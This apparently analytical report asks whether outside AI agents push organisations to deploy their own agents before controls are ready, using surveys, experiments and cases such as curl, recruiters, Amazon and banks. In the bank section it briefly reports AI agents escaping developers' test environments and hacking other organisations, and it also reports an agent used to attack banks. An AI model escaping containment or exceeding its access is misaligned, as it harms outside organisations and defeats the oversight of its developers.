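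Such an experiment could have managers from councils, hospitals and insurers run a simulated complaints office for twelve simulated months, with pay that depends on the office's results. Researchers would randomly assign each manager to one of three conditions: an ordinary flow of letters, the heavier flow that outside AI agents produce, or an equally heavy flow that managers know was written by people. The third condition would let researchers distinguish a reaction to AI from a reaction to extra work.

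Every manager would have the same options each month: hire staff, introduce a structured form, join a shared filter, buy a tool that only sorts letters, or deploy an agent. Access limits, monitoring, human approval and a way to undo the agent's actions would take three months and some of the budget to set up, but managers could deploy without them. The researchers could then record losses, deployments and missing controls separately.

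Suppose each condition has 300 managers, and 60 deploy an agent with the ordinary flow while 105 do so when facing outside agents. If half of the deployers in each condition lack controls, there are 30 premature deployments with the ordinary flow and about 52 with outside agents. Outside agents would then have caused about 22 more premature deployments without making the managers who deployed any less careful. If instead 80% of the deployers facing outside agents lacked controls, that condition would have 84 premature deployments, and outside agents would have made managers both more likely to deploy and less likely to have controls when they did.

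To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the experiment would need about 140 managers per condition if deployment rose from 20% to 35%. It would need about 1,100 per condition if deployment rose from 20% to 25%, the size of the difference between exposed and unexposed councils in the invented example.

Simulated offices would still leave out boards, budgets and vendors. Researchers couldn't ethically flood real councils with complaints, but if more councils wanted a shared filter than a pilot scheme could serve, a lottery could decide which got it first. A year later, researchers could check whether the councils still without the filter had deployed more agents than those with it, and which controls those agents had at launch.

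## Surveys of why organisations adopt AI agents

In surveys, unlike in the experiments, managers answer questions about decisions in their own organisations. Companies that sell AI or security products report that many executives feel pushed to adopt AI quickly. Official surveys cover this pressure less, but they are a better guide to how many organisations have adopted AI because of it.

### What executives report

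Between February and April 2025, IBM (2025) surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries with the research firm Oxford Economics. Of these, 64% said the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. Only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" when adopting technology. At least 27% therefore reported the pressure without endorsing haste, which is consistent with cautious organisations feeling pushed to adopt.

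But "some technologies" might not include agents, or even AI. A company can also fully control a tool whose value it doesn't understand, so the 64% doesn't measure premature deployment.

Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) comes closer to measuring defensive adoption. Of 3,700 business and IT decision makers, 67% had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven described those concerns as "extreme" but said they were overridden to keep pace with competitors and internal demand. That could be one in seven of the whole sample (about 530 people) or of those who felt pressured (about 350).

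People who feel pressured can still refuse, so the 67% may include many who deployed nothing. The one in seven are better evidence because their concerns were overridden. But the survey item combines competition with internal demand, so a hospital whose doctors want a chatbot would give the same answer as a software firm losing customers to a rival. Neither answer concerns attackers or applicants. Only 48% of the sample expected agentic AI to improve cyber defence significantly in the short term, so about half had little reason to buy an agent for protection.

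A third survey, by IBM (2026), covered 2,000 senior technology executives between January and April 2026. Only 11% believed they were fully ready for the scale of agent deployment they expected over the next year, and 77% said AI adoption was already outpacing governance. Their organisations averaged 54 incidents in the past year in which an agent did something unintended or harmful that a person had to correct. About nine of the 54 took more than four hours to contain.

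IBM's 11% counts only respondents who gave the most confident answer. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses for the British government's technology department, published the full range of answers. Among businesses already using AI, 13% felt completely ready to use more of it, close to IBM's figure, but another 41% felt fairly ready and only 12% felt unready. Both surveys rely on managers' own assessments of readiness, and neither checked which controls were in place.

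In the 2026 survey, 80% of the executives also reported that their chief executive had ordered an AI transformation. These orders could explain much of the haste, even if other parties' agents had no influence. The chief executives may have been reacting to rivals or attackers without the technology executives knowing. IBM also reports that organisations with controls built into their AI systems deploy 16 times as many agents as those that rely on manual governance. If so, most agents may be in organisations with better controls, even if most organisations have poor ones.

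IBM sells AI and tools for governing it, and Trend Micro sells AI security, so both gain if customers feel rushed and unprepared. In the foreword to the 2025 study, IBM's vice chairman wrote that leaders who don't use AI are "making a conscious business decision not to compete". Neither company says in its announcement how it found its respondents. Davis and colleagues warn in a Hoover Institution paper that it is unclear whether respondents to paid internet surveys of executives really are executives.

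### One factor among many, or the main reason

Competition looks much less important when a survey asks for main reasons. DSIT asked businesses that were using, planning to use or considering AI why they were mainly interested in it. The most common reason was efficiency or productivity, mentioned by 65%. Only 12% mentioned competition, and 12% mentioned keeping up with industry trends or technological advances.

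The RBA's *Technology Investment and AI* (2025) shows the same effect within one survey. Australia's central bank interviewed 105 mostly medium and large firms about their technology spending over the past five years. Few called competitive pressure a dominant motive, but 80% called it somewhat important, so a headline reporting either result would be accurate.

The firms' most prominent area of spending was protection against cyber risks. This is the closest any of these surveys comes to identifying defence against attackers as a reason to adopt agents. However, the spending covered security technology in general, and the firms had made little practical use of agents. They may have been defending themselves for years without deploying any.

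DSIT's answer on competition also combines gaining an advantage with keeping up, and only keeping up is defensive. Other surveys cover just one of the two. In PwC's survey on AI agents, 73% agreed that their use of agents would give them a significant competitive advantage within a year. Tech Monitor reports that 87% of 1,484 IT leaders told Cloudera, a data-software company, that investing in agents was essential to stay competitive. PwC's result is about gaining an advantage, while Cloudera's is closer to fear of falling behind, though the same executive could easily agree with both statements.

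In 100 follow-up interviews in Britain, many adopters named staying competitive as their primary reason, although few had mentioned competition in the survey. Perhaps "efficiency" is often a short answer for the same motive, since a haulier might want lower costs because its rivals have them. The interviewees had also volunteered for a longer conversation, so they may not be typical. Some sounded more influenced by fashion than by losses. One small transport firm said that "everyone seems to be using it and everyone is talking about it". Adopters tended to believe that most businesses used AI, although DSIT's survey put the share at 16%.

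### Telling firms about their competitors

*Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with euro-area firms, designed by Baumann and colleagues, that does not rely on managers' stated motives. In December 2025, the European Central Bank's regular business survey asked firms to estimate what share of comparable domestic firms had invested in AI. About 80% guessed too low, and across all firms the estimates were on average 18 percentage points too low.

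The researchers then told a random half of the firms the true share for their country, sector and size. Those firms then planned to put almost 2 percentage points more of their total investment into AI, a sizeable increase given that the survey average was 9%. Experiments in Germany and Italy also found that accurate information about competitors raised firms' adoption plans.

This trial is the best survey evidence that other firms' adoption causes a firm to want more AI. But it can't show whether firms feared competitors, followed a trend, or learned from others' example. Researchers could narrow this down by telling some firms about adoption in an unrelated industry. If those firms also planned to use more AI, rivalry couldn't be the reason. The trial also measured only plans for AI in general, so it can't show whether any firm deployed an agent, or deployed one it couldn't control.

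If high adoption figures lead more organisations to adopt AI agents, inflated figures could add to the pressure. In early 2025, 61% of the chief executives in IBM's survey said they were actively adopting agents. In the same months, DSIT found that 7% of British businesses using AI had agents, or about 1% of all British businesses. The samples differ greatly, and "adopting" can include preparation. Still, a manager who took 61% as normal would feel much further behind than one who had seen the 1% figure.

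### How much organisations use AI

Estimates of AI use depend heavily on the survey question. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, as of 3 May 2026, 19.8% of American businesses had used AI in at least one business function in the previous two weeks. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), which draws on surveys of senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, puts AI use at 69% of firms.

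Heavy use varies much less. The table compares the euro-area survey with two others. *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026) reports one from the ONS, the British statistics office, and *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications* (Chawla and Arnburg, 2026) reports a Bank of Canada survey with 314 responses.

| Survey | Firms covered | Any use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|
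| ONS | UK businesses with 10 or more staff, June 2026 | 35% | About 3.5% ("extensive") |
| Chawla and Arnburg | Canadian firms, December 2025 | 58%, including pilots | 8% ("significant") |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Euro-area firms, December 2025 | About 70%, including experiments | 7% ("significant") |

None of these figures is for agents alone. ONS is still exploring how to measure them, and DSIT's 7% is from early 2025, which makes it too old to describe agents now. Few of DSIT's interviewees could explain what agentic AI was, so even a direct question about it may produce unreliable answers.

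Records of actual use avoid that problem. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed OpenAI's data on ChatGPT Enterprise, its paid product for workplaces. The amount of text it generated grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among organisations that already had it in June 2025. The overwhelming majority came from ChatGPT and other non-agentic tools, rather than from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. So AI use can rise greatly while agents account for only a small part of it. The data exclude other companies' products and software that customers build on OpenAI's models, which is where many specialised agents would be.

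The American listed companies that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise had median revenue of $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for those that hadn't. They had also invested more per employee in organisation, research and software beforehand. This fits poorly with the idea that outside pressure drives the weakest organisations to adopt first. But the comparison omits councils, hospitals and small private firms, and the data cover use but not motives. OpenAI also employed or paid all the researchers.

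A rush should also lead organisations to adopt AI sooner than they had planned. According to TechInformed, a July 2026 paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that just over 20% of American businesses in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that expected and actual use were similarly close in the first half of 2025. In 2023, businesses had adopted AI more slowly than they expected.

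These figures show no sign of a widespread unplanned rush into AI. They are weaker evidence about agents, because a firm that replaces a chatbot with an agent counts as an AI user both before and after the switch. Managers may also have factored outside pressure into their plans.

### Organisations that are still waiting

Most Canadian organisations that don't use AI said they had no need for it, and 81% of British businesses with no plans to adopt AI hadn't identified a use for it. This is only weak evidence against the claim that other parties' agents pressure organisations to deploy their own, since a business with no use for AI may also have little contact with outside agents.

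Organisations that want AI but hold back are more informative. Of the 219 British businesses planning to adopt it, 32% said they weren't ready and 43% cited unclear regulation as an obstacle. In IBM's 2026 survey, 59% of technology executives named security and compliance concerns among the top barriers to deploying more agents. Caution evidently still restrains some organisations, but most of the businesses that DSIT interviewed said their doubts about trusting AI hadn't stopped or delayed them.

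Surveys may also not show when firms are deliberately waiting. Chawla and Arnburg's questionnaire, which they publish in full, offers non-adopters reasons such as cost, lack of skills, regulation and ethics. A firm waiting for agents to become safer would have to choose "other".

Banks and insurers are often cautious. The U.S. Census Bureau found that 33.9% of finance and insurance businesses used AI in May 2026, with no significant change since December, and about 39% expected to be using it within six months. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found higher rates, of 50% to 60%, among very large firms in finance, information and professional services. Its data come from about 117,000 businesses, but only around 10% of those contacted replied.

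There is very little survey evidence on government and public hospitals. ONS and DSIT both leave out public administration and public health services, so their figures don't cover councils like Wiltshire. *Inside the C-suite*, an undated survey from the consultancy BCG and the news company Axios, reports that 33% of leaders in government, nonprofits and associations felt no pressure to invest in AI yet but expected to. In healthcare and life sciences, 26% said the same. The published results need care because they are hard to reconcile. They put the share of leaders who feel competitive pressure at 72% overall but at only 16% to 24% in three of the four American regions, which is possible only if at least 63% of the respondents were in the Northeast.

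### Questions that would separate the motives

A better survey would describe what an agent does instead of relying on the word "agent". It would include organisations that considered using an agent and decided to wait. It would also ask who approved the agent, because staff sometimes adopt AI without a formal decision. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, workers used AI in 23% of American firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function.

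Three questions would then cover most of what is missing:

1. What did most to make you consider an agent when you did, rather than a year later?
   - AI used by attackers, applicants, customers or suppliers was costing us money or staff time.
   - Competitors using AI were taking our customers or undercutting our prices.
   - Similar organisations were adopting agents, and we didn't want to look behind.
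   - Our board, owners or chief executive told us to.
   - We expected it to save money or improve our work, whatever others did.
2. If that reason had disappeared six months before your decision, would you have deployed an agent at the same time, later, or not at all?
3. If you deployed one, which of these were working on the day it went live: limits on what it could access, monitoring, human approval for high-impact actions, and a tested way to undo its mistakes?

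Respondents who choose "orders from above" should also say what prompted the orders, since a board may have acted after an attack. The second question is the weakest, because people are poor judges of what they would have done. Researchers could check the answers to it with a trial like the euro-area one, by telling a random half of councils how much a shared filter would reduce AI-written complaints and then asking all the councils about their plans.

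Suppose 400 organisations had deployed agents and 60 of them chose the first reason. If 40 of the 60 would otherwise have waited, and 25 of those 40 lacked at least one control at launch, then 25 of the 400 deployments, or about 6%, would be both premature and due to outside agents. A survey of the same 400 organisations could still have the headline finding that 67% had felt under pressure.

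## What banks, recruiters, software maintainers and retailers have done

Unlike surveys, case reports often record what reached an organisation, what it tried first and what it ended up adopting. They are a poor guide to how common each response is, because researchers and journalists pick cases that stand out. Recruiters come closest to saying that they adopted AI because other people had.

### Recruiters who met AI with AI

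Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States between September and December 2025 for *Resume-ing Control* (2026). They report that the recruiters first adopted generative AI because applying for a job had become so easy. In the past, people often ruled themselves out of jobs that didn't suit them. Recruiters now believed that applicants were letting AI apply without checking, and one couldn't understand why a salesperson had applied to be a content editor. These irrelevant applications gave recruiters a reason to rely on automated filters.

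The recruiters thought applicants then used AI to get past the filters by rewriting their résumés to match the job description. Several recruiters had come to distrust a perfect match, and one treated words in bold as a "yellow flag". Some lost faith in written applications, so they fell back on gut instinct and on whether a candidate would suit the company's culture. Surati and colleagues warn that this could let bias back in.

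The interviews support the claim that losses cause adoption, but they can't show how often this happens. The paper doesn't count the recruiters who gave this reason, and the remarks it quotes at that point are complaints about applications, not accounts of deciding to adopt AI. Interviewees also named other pressures. One company had set every department a goal of using AI more, and one recruiter said of companies in general, "if you're not using it, you're gonna die". These recruiters might have adopted AI even if applicants had never used it.

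The sample also rules out a comparison with recruiters who held back from using AI. Surati and colleagues contacted 560 people who reported using generative AI in hiring, and 19 of them took part. The other three participants came through acquaintances and referrals. A recruiter who received the same flood of applications but hired an assistant instead of using AI wouldn't have qualified. The study also depends on recruiters' guesses about which applications involved AI, and a one-click application form could lead salespeople to apply for editing jobs without using AI.

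Most of the tools the recruiters had adopted were far from being agents. Fourteen of the 22 recruiters used ChatGPT, and several used programs that transcribe and summarise interviews. One recruiter passed the summary to the hiring manager and said that people very rarely went back to the transcript, though it would have let them check the AI's work.

At least one company had gone further and used an agent to screen résumés. The agent approved about 15% of applicants, and the recruiter could move them to an interview "almost blindly". She still felt in control, because she was responsible for the result and the agent did only what she told it to do.

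The weak point in such a system is the applicants whom the recruiter never sees. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the agent rejects 850, of whom 34 would have done the job well. The recruiter looks only at the other 150, so she cannot notice the loss. If somebody read 50 of the rejected applications at random, they would have almost a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 34. This check would take an afternoon and give the company some of the monitoring that readiness requires.

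Surati and colleagues don't say whether the company made checks like this, or whether it bought the agent because applicants were using AI. The company may have deployed the agent defensively and too early, or it may have wanted to save time and had good controls that the interview didn't cover.

Despite this, recruiters reported only marginal efficiency gains, and some thought that poorly matched hires were leaving sooner. If their impressions are right, their own AI offset only a small share of the losses that applicants' AI caused them, and they would have lost little by waiting, according to the simple waiting rule.

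### Employers who stopped relying on cover letters

Employers on Freelancer.com, a website for short-term remote work, faced AI-written applications and adapted without needing AI of their own. Workers there bid for a job by naming a price and writing a short cover letter. On 19 April 2023 the site launched, without notice, a tool that wrote a cover letter to fit the job post. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, and employers couldn't tell who had used it.

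Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed 5.8 million bids for about 114,000 jobs between January and September 2023. They measured how closely each letter's wording matched the job post. After the launch, letters from workers who had the tool became better matched relative to those from workers who didn't. The weakest writers improved most, so a well-matched letter revealed less about who had written it.

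Before the letter-writing tool launched, employers were more likely to contact workers whose letters fitted the job. Afterwards, the correlation between fit and being contacted fell by 52%, and the correlation between fit and job offers became negative. Fit also became less correlated with being contacted for letters written without the tool. A worker who had spent twenty minutes on a letter lost some of the benefit because others could produce a similar one in seconds, which is an externality among applicants.

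Employers turned to work histories instead. The correlation between being contacted and the site's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past jobs and reviews, rose by 22%. Employers with recent hiring experience discounted the letters most. This roughly matches the applicant-screening model, in which employers should change what they pay attention to.

Cui and colleagues found no change in how many people employers interviewed or hired, how many jobs workers completed, or what they were paid, so employers don't seem to have lost much. Newcomers may have lost more, since employers now cared more about workers' history on the site, and newcomers had none.

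The 52% comes from a before-and-after comparison, so the new tool may not account for all of it. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its strongest model, a month earlier, and that may also have contributed. This matters little here, because both explanations involve applicants' AI. The age of the data is a bigger limitation, because in 2023 a worker still had to find the job and click the button, and an agent could now do both.

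Freelancer.com also had two features that most employers lack. It capped each worker's monthly bids, at six on the free plan and 100 on the cheapest plan that included the tool. By default, it also ranked bids by reputation score. The average job still attracted 51 bids, but the site sorted them using records that a chatbot couldn't improve. A company that takes applications through an open web form has no cap and no shared record of past work, which may be why recruiters felt they needed their own filters.

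### How curl's maintainers coped with AI-written reports

Few organisations have documented their response to outside AI as fully as the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. It is used in phones, cars, televisions and online services, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has perhaps 30 billion installations. The maintainers used to pay bounties to people who reported security flaws. During 2025, people hoping for a reward sent them more and more AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one that cited a function curl doesn't have and a crash that never happened.

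Stenberg tried several milder remedies first, according to the Linux news site LWN. He added a form that asked people whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little better. The bounty ended at the start of February 2026, and curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now excludes rewards.

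The false reports almost disappeared, but more reports arrived than ever. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that reports that April were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15% to 16% of them identified real vulnerabilities. Ending the bounty may have deterred people who wanted easy money. Better AI probably contributed more to the change, since maintainers of over two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend.

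Accurate reports took more work than false ones. Someone has to confirm the problem, judge how serious it is, write a fix, trace when the flaw first appeared and explain it to the public. Stenberg estimates that assessing a report takes hours or days, and by May more than one was arriving each day. In *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), he wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. He later mentioned about ten new reports a day in his newsletter *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026). If each took three hours, a small team would have 30 hours of work a day.

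The same imbalance occurs outside curl. Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them would take $128,000 of engineers' time, before any fixes. A company that scans its own software pays for both the scan and the checking, so it may decide to scan less, but someone who scans curl pays only for the scan.

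### Why the maintainers couldn't ignore the reports

curl's maintainers gain something from most AI-written reports, since each problem they fix improves the program, whereas a council gains little from a ten-page complaint that could have been one paragraph. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) responds to people who tell him to reject anything involving AI. He argues that refusing to look at real flaws would leave curl's users exposed. Some of the developers also sell support contracts that include secure releases. By October every recent report had involved AI to some extent, so a ban would have meant rejecting all of them.

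Curl's maintainers also cannot just declare minor flaws unimportant. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that the worldwide catalogue of known vulnerabilities has an appeals process, so if the maintainers decline to register a genuine flaw, somebody else will.

The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports throughout July 2026, though one person emailed Stenberg anyway. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) reports that nothing in those weeks required emergency action and that the team came back rested, having caught up on work it enjoyed. He had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break, but no worried company signed up, which he took as a sign that commercial users weren't alarmed.

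The break is modest evidence that an organisation under this kind of pressure can wait. Stenberg wrote on the day it ended, which was too early to know whether attackers had used flaws that went unreported in July. curl also had an advantage that many targets lack, because nobody had found a high-severity flaw in it since October 2023. A break also only postpones work, and the ten reports a day came less than three months later, though nobody can tell how many of them the break had delayed.

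Since 26 October the maintainers have asked people to report minor and moderate flaws in public and to keep only serious ones private. Outsiders can now help assess the public reports and write fixes, so more people can share the work, though each report takes as much of it as before. The maintainers also limited each person to two open code contributions after a rise in AI-assisted changes, some from contributors who didn't seem to understand them.

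Attackers can read the public reports too, and Stenberg acknowledges that they get slightly longer to exploit a flaw "at the expense of existing curl users". The maintainers have relieved their own overload by accepting more risk for others, such as hospitals that run curl, who had no say in the decision. This isn't quite diversion, because the maintainers haven't sent attackers towards anyone in particular.

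It is too soon to judge whether the policy works. The reports fell to eight in one week, none of them a real vulnerability, according to *Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026. The same issue also reports that curl had merged code from over 200 people in 2026, more than in any earlier year. Many of the newcomers use AI, so AI accounts for some of both the extra help and the extra work. Stenberg now spends more time reviewing their contributions.

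### The AI that curl did adopt

curl's maintainers also use AI themselves, in a limited way. They have added AI tools that analyse code and comment on proposed changes. According to *Daniel's week* of 5 December 2026, people still review and approve every contribution. Stenberg's slides list these tools after the rise in AI-written reports, without claiming that one led to the other.

His reasoning about a third tool is more clearly defensive. In late October a maintainer signed curl up for OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches important free software for flaws. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, points out that if curl hadn't asked for the findings, someone else would probably have discovered the same problems and reported them separately. Anthropic runs the scans on its own machines and sends the results, so the maintainers benefited from a powerful model without giving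 it any control over curl.

On 5 November Anthropic sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email.

| Maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The one wrong finding is the best argument in curl's record for human approval. It had the problem backwards, and the recommended fix would have created the vulnerability it described. An agent with permission to apply its own repairs could have made curl less safe while reporting a success. Even one error in 45 matters because a flaw in curl can reach billions of devices.

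The service also added to the maintainers' workload instead of reducing it. Forty-one of the 45 findings were real problems of some kind, and 11 of those were still unfixed about two weeks later. Another 25 findings arrived in early December, just before a release, and the maintainers put them aside. Stenberg is willing to reconsider taking part if the findings stay so trivial. Leaving would be easy because the scanner runs elsewhere, whereas an organisation that has rebuilt its work around an agent would not find it easy to stop using it.

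### Amazon's attempt to keep a shopping agent out

Retailers can try to block an outside agent, but Amazon's experience suggests that the courts may not help them. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, look for products and buy them as the customer directs. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it wouldn't authorise this, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

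Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against unauthorised computer access. In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. The judge thought that customers' permission for the assistant did not override Amazon's refusal, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

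The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed and removed the injunction on 4 August because it found that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims. It held that Perplexity doesn't itself "access" Amazon's computers through the assistant, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

The ruling doesn't give every shopping agent a right of entry. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity* reports that the judges limited their decision to the facts before them and left open whether an agent's maker might be liable on other legal grounds. The ruling also concerned the temporary order, not the outcome of the lawsuit. Still, Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), lawyers who advise retailers, call it an early and influential guide to the legal responses available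 to shops.

How much the assistant harms Amazon is disputed. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports Perplexity's argument that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and show customers more advertising. If Perplexity is right, others gain much of what Amazon loses, as happens when a rival's costs fall. Amazon would also be a poor example of a cautious organisation, since it already has its own AI tools.

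A smaller shop that has no AI might feel more pressure, but deploying an agent wouldn't necessarily relieve it. Suppose a bookshop loses £2,000 a month in impulse purchases because customers' agents buy only what they were asked to buy. The shop could add a sales assistant to its website, but customers who like their own agents have no reason to talk to it. If the assistant won back a tenth of the lost sales, the shop would gain only £200 a month.

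Retailers that block agents may lose customers to shops that allow them. Blocking is also technically difficult, because an agent that uses a customer's account and doesn't identify itself looks much like the customer. Measures strict enough to stop it will also stop some human customers.

### Banks under pressure to be fast and careful

Banks risk more from outside agents than lost advertising. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to hack South Korean banks. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report this in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, along with a senior European banker's worry that AI could do major damage to banks and markets within six months.

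In May 2026, British financial authorities urged firms to deploy automation and AI defences that can react about as quickly as AI-driven attackers, according to Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI*. That same month, Britain's cybersecurity agency and its five partners were telling organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, so a bank that took both pieces of advice at face value could be unsure which to follow.

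Muncaster (2026), in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, quotes a letter to finance ministers and central bankers dated 28 August from Andrew Bailey, chair of the Board, which monitors risks to global markets. Bailey saw "significant opportunities to strengthen cyber defense" in the most advanced AI, but wanted resilience and preparedness to keep pace. He also warned that installing repairs faster could cause new problems if banks couldn't adapt their procedures for changing, testing and restoring systems.

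The letter followed several incidents in which AI agents escaped developers' test environments and hacked other organisations. One involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These were serious failures of control but are weak evidence about defensive adoption, because the developers were testing their own models and the accounts don't suggest that other parties' agents had pushed them to do so.

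By October, three American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks about their use of advanced AI. According to Anand and colleagues' sources, the regulators wanted to know whether banks use agents in cyber defence and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The regulators therefore seem to think that banks may be using such agents, but their questions don't show how many do, or why.

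Most of the apparent contradiction disappears if a bank decides separately for each action how much freedom to give its software. Software could cut off a suspicious laptop within seconds, since staff can reconnect it in minutes if the alarm was false, but it would need a person's approval to shut down card payments. AI could also speed up repairs by only ranking flaws by urgency, without making any repairs. Deciding action by action follows the six agencies' own advice to classify actions by how easily someone can undo them.

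A bank still can't always both follow the rule about low-risk tasks and match attackers' speed. Suppose an attacker can reach the payment system in ten minutes and the manager on call takes fifteen to respond. The bank can break the rule by letting the software act alone under conditions it has set in advance, accept that it will sometimes be too late, or redesign its systems so that the attack takes longer.

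Bailey's other recommendation is useful whether a bank deploys agents now or waits. He wants institutions to be able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning from machines with nothing on them. A bank that can do this loses less in an attack, which makes waiting less risky. It would also recover more easily if its own agent wrecked a system, which makes deploying less dangerous and an early deployment less likely to be premature. But rebuilding can't undo the theft of money or customer records.

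Banks' reported responses have been fairly conventional. After AI-assisted analysis exposed new vulnerabilities, banks in the United States, Europe and Japan reviewed old systems and sped up repairs, according to Digital Watch's *Financial institutions increase cyber defences following AI security findings*. Smaller banks relied on information from larger ones, so a small bank can learn what to fix without running the AI that found the problem.

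Advice from supervisors could also push banks that no agent has attacked to buy AI defences. Outside agents would still be part of the cause, because the supervisors were responding to them. Comparing heavily attacked banks with others would miss this effect, because both groups received the same advice. A better test would compare banks before and after the advice, or across countries whose supervisors gave different advice.

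### The responses side by side

| Who responded | What reached them | Main cost | What they did | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters in the interviews | Applications they believed AI had written | Irrelevant applicants and résumés they couldn't trust | Used chatbots, filters and interview summaries; relied more on instinct | Mostly simpler AI tools, with at least one agent |
| Employers on Freelancer.com | Cover letters fitted to the job by AI | Letters became a poorer guide to workers | Gave more weight to work histories | A change in selection, with no AI required |
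| curl's maintainers | AI-written reports, at first false and later mostly accurate | Long hours and strain | Ended the bounty, paused for a month, made minor reports public and limited contributions; added AI review and scanning | Mostly rule changes, plus AI tools with human approval |
| Amazon | A shopping agent that didn't identify itself | Disputed; possibly advertising income | Refused permission and sued | Blocking through the courts, so far without success |
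| Banks | AI-assisted attacks and newly discovered flaws | Urgent repairs and a higher risk of a breach | Sped up repairs and, at smaller banks, used larger banks' intelligence | Mostly conventional security; regulators are asking about agents |

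## Shared defences: what they have found, fixed and left undone

A shared defence is protection produced jointly or for many organisations at once. Smaller banks used one when they learned from larger banks which flaws to fix. A shared defence can let a cautious organisation avoid deploying its own agent, because it lowers the loss from waiting. In early 2026, for example, an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that often runs firewalls. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. OpenBSD's maintainers repaired it, so a clinic with such a firewall only had to install the update. Pooled data on attacks can help in the same way. If one council recognises a phishing email and reports it, forty others can block it within an hour.

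Shared repairs and warnings mainly help against attacks, though a shared filter could also reduce the volume of AI-written letters. They do little about a rival's lower fees or a supplier's agent that bargains well. They are less likely than defences an organisation buys for itself to divert attacks to others, since others running the same software get the same repair.

### Project Glasswing

The model that found the OpenBSD flaw was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to release to the public. On 7 April 2026 the company began giving selected organisations access, as its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source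 security groups.

The partners mostly scan their own software. Anthropic separately scans open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Accounts of the project often mix up the two sets of results. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 97 patches alongside the partners' 10,000 flaws, but those patches were for flaws found in the open-source scan.

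Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by late May. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of which were of high or critical severity. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries began to join in June, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications.

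The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives the latest total for partners as at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and reports another 5,500 from the open-source scan by October. The 129,000 includes flaws of every severity, so it isn't comparable with May's 10,000. Across both sets, more than 33,000 were rated high or critical. Anthropic considers this an undercount, because only some partners answered its survey, and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

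Outsiders can't check the partners' figures and can learn little from them about repairs. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of the partners surveyed disclosed how many flaws they had patched. Repairs can be fast when whoever finds a flaw also controls the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a company's own code with a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

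### From finding to patch in open-source software

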